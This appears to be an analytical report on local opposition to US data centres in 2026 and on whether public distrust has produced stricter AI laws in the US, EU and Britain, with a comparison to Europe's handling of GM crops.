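Reported totals for opposed data centre projects include many that were delayed rather than blocked. In its first report, which covered two years, Data Center Watch counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones, so only 28% of the total value was blocked. If the same share applied in early 2026, opponents would have blocked about $37 billion of the $130 billion reported for that period. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) leaves the delays out of its headline, as does *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of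 data center projects* (Uko, 2026), which covers the second quarter.

Other trackers use narrower definitions. Relae, a climate company, counts only projects that community opposition stopped. It found 16 between July and September 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally refused seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). The research service Heatmap Pro counted two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025 (cited in Uptime Institute, 2026, *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows*). The market research firm Industrial Info Resources had a longer list of cancelled and delayed projects that were due to start construction between 2025 and 2027 (Egan).

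| Tracker and period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed by opposition | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Data Center Watch, April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed by opposition | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Relae, July–September 2026 | Stopped by opposition | 16 | $64 billion | $4.0 billion |
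| Industrial Info Resources, late 2025 | Cancelled or delayed | 112 | $58 billion | $0.5 billion |

Relae's average project value is eight times Industrial Info Resources'. Some projects are much bigger than others, but the trackers probably also value them differently. A data centre's value depends greatly on whether the figure covers the computers as well as the building. The number of projects is therefore a safer measure than their dollar value, though it counts a small warehouse and a huge campus equally.

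The announced value is also what a developer hoped to spend, often over many years. If a council refuses permission, the developer still has most of the money and can build somewhere else. The refusal may be a loss to the town, but the country loses the investment only if nobody makes it elsewhere in the country.

Cancellations have risen partly because developers are proposing more data centres. Heatmap counters, according to Gizmodo, that cancellations quadrupled in 2025 while data centres' electricity use grew by only about 22%. But electricity use depends on data centres that already exist, so it would be better to compare cancellations with the number of new proposals, which may have grown much faster.

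Most of the cancellations in 2025 were in states served by PJM, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. PJM is the grid region with the strongest evidence that data centres raise electricity bills. Texas had many projects and no cancellations linked to local opposition. This pattern is consistent with people reacting to local costs, but Texas counties also have little power over zoning, so opponents there have fewer ways to stop a project.

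### Late for other reasons

Many data centres would be late even if nobody protested. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that developers planned to complete 140 US projects in 2026, which would need 16 gigawatts of power. The research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of them to run late because of limited power, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), only nine projects in the firm's database had been cancelled, and more than a quarter of the projects due in 2025 had been late.

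News outlets turned this estimate into a claim that half of the year's capacity was delayed or cancelled. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reply that many of the late projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. One developer in Texas announced a five-gigawatt campus, with the first 300 megawatts due that year, but satellite pictures showed no construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts and has an interest in discrediting cheaper ones. Still, their criticism is persuasive, because announcing a data centre costs almost nothing. Developers in Texas had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts of new demand to a grid whose record peak demand is about 85 gigawatts.

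The larger estimates of what opponents have stopped are less reliable because they may include projects that had no customer, power supply or financing. Such projects might have failed even if councils had approved them.

### The November votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided about 40 local measures on data centres (41 by one count), and only one result favoured the industry. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters overall sided against data centres.

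Other counts are slightly higher. Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) cites 45 measures, and Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, refers to thirteen states. Some of these counts may include votes from earlier in the year. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, found that 46 of the year's 47 results up to 13 November limited data centres. All of these sources report only one exception.

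The measures listed in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) include limits on power use, rules that require voters' approval for a project, and advisory questions, which usually have no legal force. Mahoney therefore overstates the measures' effect in writing that the successful ones either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Some of the votes rejected a particular project, while others were precautions in places where nobody had proposed one. In Ohio, a campaign called Conserve Ohio backed restrictions in ten cities and villages and won every vote, several with 70% or more.

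In Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, voters rejected a proposal for independent reviews and public hearings on large developments by 325 to 105. The result was an exception to the trend of towns voting against data centres, but it was not clearly a vote for them. The proposal would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre that the town had already allowed, and the mayor, who opposed the proposal, disputed that the vote was a referendum on data centres (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

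These places are not a random sample of American towns, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have organised, and a town that welcomes a data centre has no reason to hold a vote. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the November measures. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents submitted 425 signatures for each of two December referendums on financing a data centre.

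The 77% is nevertheless close to national opinion. In the Annenberg survey, 61% opposed local data centres and 14% supported them, so about 81% of those who took a side were opposed. The selection of towns therefore may not have exaggerated public opposition by much. The selection matters more for predicting whether data centres get built, because a developer who loses in 40 towns can still look for one where nobody has organised against the project.

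### Pauses in New York and Texas

By summer 2026, New York and Texas had both paused permits for large new data centres. New York's legislature had passed a one-year pause, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*. The Texas government began an audit of data centre projects. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) includes this audit among the steps that give officials time to write new rules.

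The pause in Texas could matter far more than most moratoria because so many developers want to build there. Local moratoria often cover places with little development to stop. At least four counties in Indiana have enacted one, but SemiAnalysis found only early-stage projects in the places it examined that had moratoria. Data Center Watch notes that governments are increasingly acting before a developer has proposed anything. Acting this early has little effect at first but leaves developers with fewer places to choose from later.

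### What happened in Maine?

Maine came close to enacting the first statewide moratorium, though accounts conflict on how close. In April 2026, its legislature approved a bill that would have barred new data centres using at least 20 megawatts until November 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) accurately reported the legislature's approval, but the bill still needed Governor Janet Mills's signature.

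Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed the moratorium bill on 24 April. She called a moratorium "appropriate" but objected that the bill made no exception for a data centre planned for a closed paper mill in the town of Jay, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mills vetoes Maine data center ban* (2026). Local officials wanted the tax revenue and had asked her for a veto.

Data Center Watch writes that Maine came "within one House vote" of a statewide ban. Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026) records that on 29 April members voted 72 to 65 in favour of overriding the governor's veto, 20 votes short of the 92 needed. The phrase is accurate only if it means that one House roll call remained, and even then the Senate would also have had to override the veto. In mid-May, more than three weeks after the veto, Fortune described the bill as still awaiting the governor's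 decision.

Maine therefore never had a statewide moratorium, and the Jay project could go ahead. Its developer expects the data centre to open in early 2028. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that Maine had less than five megawatts of data centre capacity planned. That figure can't include Jay, because the site's owner had said the bill would end the project, and the bill covered only data centres of 20 megawatts or more. But even with Jay, the bill would have affected very little of the country's capacity.

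The dispute in Maine continues. The incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause, and the town of Hollis scheduled a vote for 8 December on its own 180-day moratorium.

### Cancelled, moved or redesigned?

Opposition has stopped some projects at the sites their developers first chose. In San Marcos, Texas, more than 100 residents spoke against a $1.5 billion campus that could have used 2.5 times the city's previous peak power demand. The council voted 5 to 2 against rezoning the land, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026). In Wake County, North Carolina, a developer withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt data centre after protests, though it blamed changes to the zoning rules.

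Other cases are harder to classify. New Brunswick, New Jersey, removed data centres from the permitted uses of a site after a developer suggested a small one but before anyone formally proposed one. In Montour County, Pennsylvania, officials blocked an expansion linked to an Amazon development that already had approval. A tracker might count either as a blocked project, although neither decision stopped construction that had already begun.

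Developers sometimes build despite local opposition. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began within weeks of a local vote against it, according to Fortune.

Large companies often move their projects when they meet resistance. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe how developers buy land in several places, then withdraw a proposal before a formal vote so that opponents elsewhere can't point to a public rejection. The developer can then try a friendlier county or submit a different design. A tracker that follows the original site would record a cancellation, even if the same computers later went into a building fifty miles away.

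Opposition can also change a project's design, as with a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, planned for the software company Oracle. The developers wanted to power it with gas turbines. State regulators received about 7,155 comments and ordered a public hearing. The turbines' emissions would also have come very close to a legal limit on pollution. In April 2026, the developers withdrew the turbine applications and proposed cleaner fuel cells instead.

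The fuel cells also needed a gas pipeline, but a state agency refused to let it cross public land, and federal regulators demanded a full review of its route. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029. The original plan was for late 2026, and Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027. Organised opponents slowed each step, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, but the developers had also chosen a design that was difficult to approve. Attributing the whole delay to either the protests or the permits would be misleading, because objections are one reason permits take longer.

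### Has AI ended up with less computing power?

Opposition had probably reduced total US computing capacity very little by mid-2026. In the six months to June, SemiAnalysis changed its end-of-2026 forecast for data centres that the largest technology companies build for themselves in North America by only about 1%. It changed its forecast for data centres that other companies build and rent out by less than 5%. If local opposition had caused large losses that year, these forecasts should have fallen further.

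Spending has also continued to grow. In May, the credit rating agency Moody's raised its forecast for investment by six large US companies to $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Moody's considered chip shortages a more urgent constraint than local opposition. By August, four large companies had raised their spending plans, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear*. Part of the increase covers higher prices, so capacity may not have grown as fast as spending.

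Fortune puts blocked projects at between 8% and 20% of a year's investment. It appears to have divided Data Center Watch's totals of $64 billion and $156 billion by Moody's figure of $785 billion for one year's actual spending. Data Center Watch's totals cover several years of planned spending and include delayed projects, which may still go ahead. The share of investment lost to opposition is therefore probably much lower.

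Introl, which serves the data centre industry, reports in *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* that construction fell despite record demand. It attributes the fall partly to local moratoria, but also to waits of 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers and a shortage of construction workers.

It is too early to rule out a larger effect. A data centre can take more than four years from the purchase of the land to completion, so most of those opening in 2026 had their sites before the recent surge in opposition. Projects that councils refused in 2026 might otherwise have opened in 2028 or later. The 25 projects that Heatmap counted as cancelled in 2025 would have used 4.7 gigawatts, equal to more than a quarter of the capacity developers planned to complete in 2026. Developers may replace that capacity elsewhere, but moving a project takes time and money.

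SemiAnalysis also made its forecast before the November votes and the latest cancellations. Moving a project elsewhere becomes harder as more places impose limits. Texas had been one of the safest places to build, so a long pause there would remove one of the main alternatives for developers that other states had turned down.

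## Has distrust produced stricter AI laws?

Distrust of AI has produced few strict laws so far. It has done more to block laws that AI companies wanted and to speed up bans on a few uses that almost nobody defends, such as sexual deepfakes. A council can refuse a data centre in one evening, but passing a law takes much longer, and public opinion can lose its influence at every step of the process.

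### How opinion becomes law

Public opinion becomes law only if enough people care about an issue to base their vote on it, or if organised groups convince politicians that voters will do so. Legislators then have to write a bill and pass it over the objections of the people it would restrict. A president or governor usually has to sign it, and officials have to enforce it.

In the United States, opinion on AI has mostly not affected how people vote. About three-quarters of Americans think the government does too little to regulate AI. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports an October poll in which less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. The economy came first with 22%. In another poll, 3% picked AI as the most important problem facing the country. A voter who wants AI regulated but worries more about her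 rent will probably vote on rent, so a politician who ignores AI is unlikely to lose her vote.

A small group of voters can still matter in a close race. If 0.5% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by one percentage point. Hashim and colleagues compare AI with abortion and gun safety, which most voters don't rank among their top five issues but which can swing elections. The people who care most about AI can have this effect only if they would otherwise have voted differently or stayed at home.

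Voters also need to know which party would do what they want. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither.

AI companies have an easier time in politics because AI rules matter more to them than almost anything else a legislature does. According to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*, the donors to Leading the Future, an election-spending network that opposes strict state rules, include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Groups that want stricter rules have since built their own network, Public First.

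### State laws get weaker on the way

State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. Roughly one in ten became law.

The best-known state AI laws were much weaker by the time governors signed them. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after technology companies lobbied heavily against it. A year later, he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

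New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and to cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. The newsletter Transformer wrote that Hochul had gutted the bill.

National opinion of AI hardly changed between Newsom's veto of one California AI bill and his signing of a later one, so it can't explain why he treated them differently. He probably signed the later bill because it was milder. Distrust may explain why legislators keep proposing AI bills, but companies seem to have had more influence over what the bills finally require.

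### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision.

Senators had reasons besides public distrust of AI to remove the ban. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected to losing their powers, and child-safety groups campaigned against the ban. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the final push to remove it, represents Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. Still, because distrust was widespread, voting against the AI companies carried little political risk.

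President Trump tried another way to override state AI laws in December 2025, with Executive Order 14365. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that the order defied voters in both Republican and Democratic states. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* describes it as a commitment that the president's allies had to turn into legislation. The White House published a policy framework in March 2026 that again focused on overriding state laws, but Congress had not passed a law to do this by the midterms.

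### Did AI decide the 2026 midterms?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) replies that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. *Inside AI’s election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) calls a similar conclusion uncontroversial, but adds that the fight over data centres was heated enough to change policy in many battleground states.

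The best evidence for Chow's view is how campaigns spent their money. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with Democratic advertisements about AI or holding technology companies to account, compared with two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, so many must have found that this one worked.

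But Tech Oversight campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, and it used a broad definition of AI messaging. One of its examples links Nevada's governor to rich Trump donors such as Elon Musk, which is as much about billionaires as about AI. The estimated $60 million comes to about $440,000 per race, a small sum for a competitive Senate campaign. A message can also test well because it reminds voters of their electricity bills. In 2025, Abigail Spanberger was elected governor of Virginia after promising to make data centres "pay their fair share" for power, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*.

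Democrats have won big without campaigning on AI. Tech Oversight itself notes that they gained 41 House seats in the 2018 midterms, under the same president, with a message about health insurance. A fairer test of Chow's claim would compare vote swings in districts that have a disputed data centre with those in similar districts that don't.

The election could still lead to stricter AI laws, because legislators can act on an issue that few people voted on. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires developers to test their most powerful models and get approval for them. The morning after the vote, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 261 representatives and 56 senators, four short of the 60 usually needed to bring a bill to a vote in the Senate. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Distrust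 would have to influence the president or many Republicans too, and Hashim thinks losing so badly might make both more willing to support such a bill.

### Why Europe postponed its own rules

The European Union adopted the AI Act, the broadest AI law in the world, in 2024. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed it in April 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. Public distrust was part of the Commission's argument for the law, but there was no widespread public anger about AI when officials and experts wrote it.

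The act's most demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, policing and border control. Their providers must manage risks, document how the systems work and let people oversee them. These rules address many of the public's complaints about bias and secrecy, and in June 2026 the EU postponed them:

| Rule | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
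| Duties for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No such ban | December 2026 |

Members of the European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). A few months earlier, a survey for the European Commission found that 80% of EU citizens wanted AI carefully regulated for safety, even if this constrained developers (European Commission, *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans*, 2026). Another 15% preferred development without restrictions (HTN, *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*).

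The official explanation is that the technical standards companies can follow to show that they comply with the act are late. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that only one standard had appeared by October 2026. Without standards, a company that sells hiring software would have to guess what counts as adequate testing for bias.

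Missing standards can explain at most part of the delay, because the EU could have kept the dates and enforced the rules gently at first. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, presented the delay as part of a campaign to make Europe more competitive by cutting paperwork. Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said Europe had to "promote innovation" to become an AI continent, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

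Postponing the rules did politicians little harm. Someone who wants AI "carefully regulated" may have no opinion on whether a duty should start in 2026 or 2027, and few people know that the duty exists. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of people were neutral about AI's merits or had no opinion. Many Europeans also share the aim of the delay. In the Commission's survey, 74% supported helping EU companies develop European AI tools, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*.

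Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed the problem, since the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Most of the duties do remain in the law, but a rejected job applicant has to wait 16 months longer for its protection. If the remaining standards are late again, companies can use the same argument for another delay.

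### The Grok images

Lawmakers can move much faster when a harm is visible. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often under the woman's own post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that it had produced about 3 million sexualised ones in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

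Governments reacted within days:

- Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia on 11 January, and the Philippines followed. All three had restored access by early February, after X promised safeguards.
- Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general began one two days later, and the European Commission did so on 26 January.
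- The British government brought into force a law against creating intimate images without consent. Parliament had passed it in 2025, but it had not yet taken effect.
- The US Senate unanimously passed a bill to let victims sue the people who make such images.

X had already begun to restrict Grok's image features. On 9 January it limited image requests on the network to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

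The scandal very probably caused the EU's new ban too. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act didn't include a ban. Parliament and the Council added one after the scandal, and negotiators agreed on it in May. CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules* links the focus on child protection to the misuse of Grok. The ban covers companies that sell image generators without reasonable safeguards, as well as apps made for the purpose.

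The same law postponed rules against biased hiring software and banned undressing apps. A woman whose picture Grok has altered can see what happened and knows which company did it, but an applicant rejected by biased software usually doesn't know what happened or which company was responsible. Few companies will openly defend undressing apps, but thousands use AI to sort job applications. Britain could also act quickly because its legislators had already written the law.

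This is strong evidence that outrage can produce AI laws, but weaker evidence that distrust can. People who love chatbots can want this ban as much as people who never use them, so it might well have passed even if most Europeans trusted AI.

### Britain drops its copyright plan

In December 2024, the British government opened a consultation on whether AI companies should be able to train their models on copyrighted work without permission. It set out four options: leave the law alone, require a licence in all cases, allow training freely, or allow it unless the owner of the work had opted out. The government preferred the last option.

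Musicians, authors and newspapers campaigned against the plan. More than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios. In the House of Lords, Beeban Kidron, a film director, led a revolt over a separate data bill, and the Lords repeatedly voted to make AI companies disclose which works they had used. The government had a large majority in the elected House of Commons and got the bill through in June 2025 without that requirement. But it had to promise a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

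Only 3% of those who answered the consultation's online questionnaire chose the opt-out, while 88% wanted licences in all cases. Most respondents had a stake in the result, but ministers could still see from the figures how few supporters they had. In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option and would gather more evidence.

The campaign therefore kept the law from becoming looser but did not make it stricter. Copyright law already favoured creators, so they only had to prevent a change. Their victory has limited practical value, because companies can train their models abroad. In November 2025, the High Court in London largely rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main complaint about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

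### A completed case: genetically modified crops

AI politics is too recent to show how years of distrust affect a technology, but the outcome is known for genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe. The first large shipments of GM soya arrived there in late 1996. Earlier that year, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of saying beef was safe. Many Europeans therefore distrusted what officials told them about food. Opposition to GM food grew over the next three years, and British supermarkets began removing it from their own-brand products.

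The EU stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998, although no law required it to. Approval needed the support of a large majority of governments, and in June 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Approvals resumed in May 2004, after the EU adopted such rules.

The number of GM field trials that companies and institutes registered in the EU fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001. In a survey for the Commission, many companies said they had cancelled GM projects because of both the uncertain rules and the lack of buyers. The halt in approvals therefore probably caused part of the fall, but it is impossible to say how much, because the supermarkets had turned against GM food at the same time.

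The effect on planting lasted much longer than the halt. In 2013, farmers in the EU grew about 148,000 hectares of GM maize, nearly all of it in Spain. This was less than 2% of the EU's maize, compared with 90% in the United States. In 2015, the EU let member states ban GM crops that it had approved, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory. EU negotiators did not agree to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants until December 2025.

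Distrust kept GM products out of Europe's fields and off its supermarket shelves, where people could see them, but Europeans kept using GM crops in animal feed. The EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, mostly GM and mostly for feed, and meat from animals that eat it needs no GM label.

### Why AI is a different case

The comparison with GM crops is weak in some important respects. GM crops needed approval before anyone could sell them, so opponents could win by preventing approval. In most countries a company can release a chatbot without permission, so opponents need a new law to stop it. Data centres are more like GM crops because they need permits, which helps explain why distrust has affected them more than it has affected chatbots.

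Shoppers also gained little from GM food. The first GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects, but bread made without them cost about the same. By contrast, around 40% of Europeans now use generative AI at least once a week, according to HTN, and many would notice if politicians banned chatbots.

Governments also see AI as a source of economic and military power, which few considered maize to be, and they fear falling behind the United States or China. Finally, Europeans can use a chatbot that an American company developed under American law, so strict European rules could drive developers away without reducing use much.

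The GM case shows that distrust can hold a technology back for decades, so the worry about AI is hard to dismiss. But the case is a poor guide to how likely the same outcome is for AI as a whole.

### Do distrust-driven rules slow AI?

Some people, including researchers writing for Brookings, fear that distrust will lead to hasty rules that slow innovation. They don't test this prediction.

The best measurements come from privacy law. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied about 4 million apps in Google's app store and found that around a third disappeared after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. The number of new apps fell by about half. The GDPR also applies to AI and has already delayed some products. In June 2024, Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after Ireland's data protection regulator objected to its plans for training on people's posts. Meta didn't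 begin releasing the assistant there until March 2025.

Italy's data protection authority also blocked a chatbot outright, making OpenAI suspend ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half over the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that hide a user's location.

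Europe's rules don't seem to have kept people from using AI for long. In 2024, Italians were at least as likely to have used generative AI as Americans of the same age, education and work status, according to a comparison by Loschiavo and colleagues. This is weak evidence about innovation, since most Italian users were presumably using American products. Europe already had few leading AI companies before the AI Act existed, so the Act can't have caused that shortage.

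### Do good rules raise trust and use?

Supporters of regulation argue that if credible rules make AI safer, people should trust it more and so use it more. The European Commission made this argument when it proposed the AI Act.

Most of the evidence that distrust has produced stricter AI laws comes from what people say in surveys. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of UK adults, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. In the EU survey, people named privacy (39%) and inaccurate information (36%) as barriers to using AI more, and rules could reduce both. But people who say a law would make them more comfortable with AI may not notice when one passes. KPMG found that most people don't know of any AI law in their country.

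Stricter rules did not clearly increase public confidence in two earlier cases. Bauer, Gerdon and colleagues surveyed the same people in Germany before and after the GDPR took effect, and also told a randomly chosen group of them about the new law. Neither comparison showed that the law had increased trust in the organisations that collect data. After the EU introduced some of the world's strictest rules on GM food, support for GM food fell from 27% in 2005 to 23% in 2010.

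Two recent trends fit the argument better. The share of EU citizens who thought their digital rights were well protected rose from 44% to 51% in a year, and 69% of people who use generative AI said they were using it more. But the AI Act's high-risk rules were not yet in force, and AI use also rose in countries without such a law. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows that workers in Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, all covered by the Act, report comparatively low trust in AI and low use of it. Workers in India and Nigeria, which have no comparable law, report the highest levels of both. The Act's rules have barely taken effect, so they can't be responsible for low trust, but the pattern shows that people can trust and use AI without such rules.

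Rules may raise adoption in a way these surveys miss. A hospital's lawyers may approve a diagnostic tool because the law specifies who is liable for its mistakes, even if patients feel no differently about it. Rules can also slow developers while encouraging users, by keeping weak products off the market and making buyers more confident in the rest.

The EU's delay gives researchers time to test this. They could ask job applicants in the EU and Britain how much they trust hiring software, and record how many employers use it, before the duties begin in December 2027 and for a few years afterwards. If trust and use then rose faster in the EU than in Britain, that would be much better evidence than another survey of whether people want more rules.
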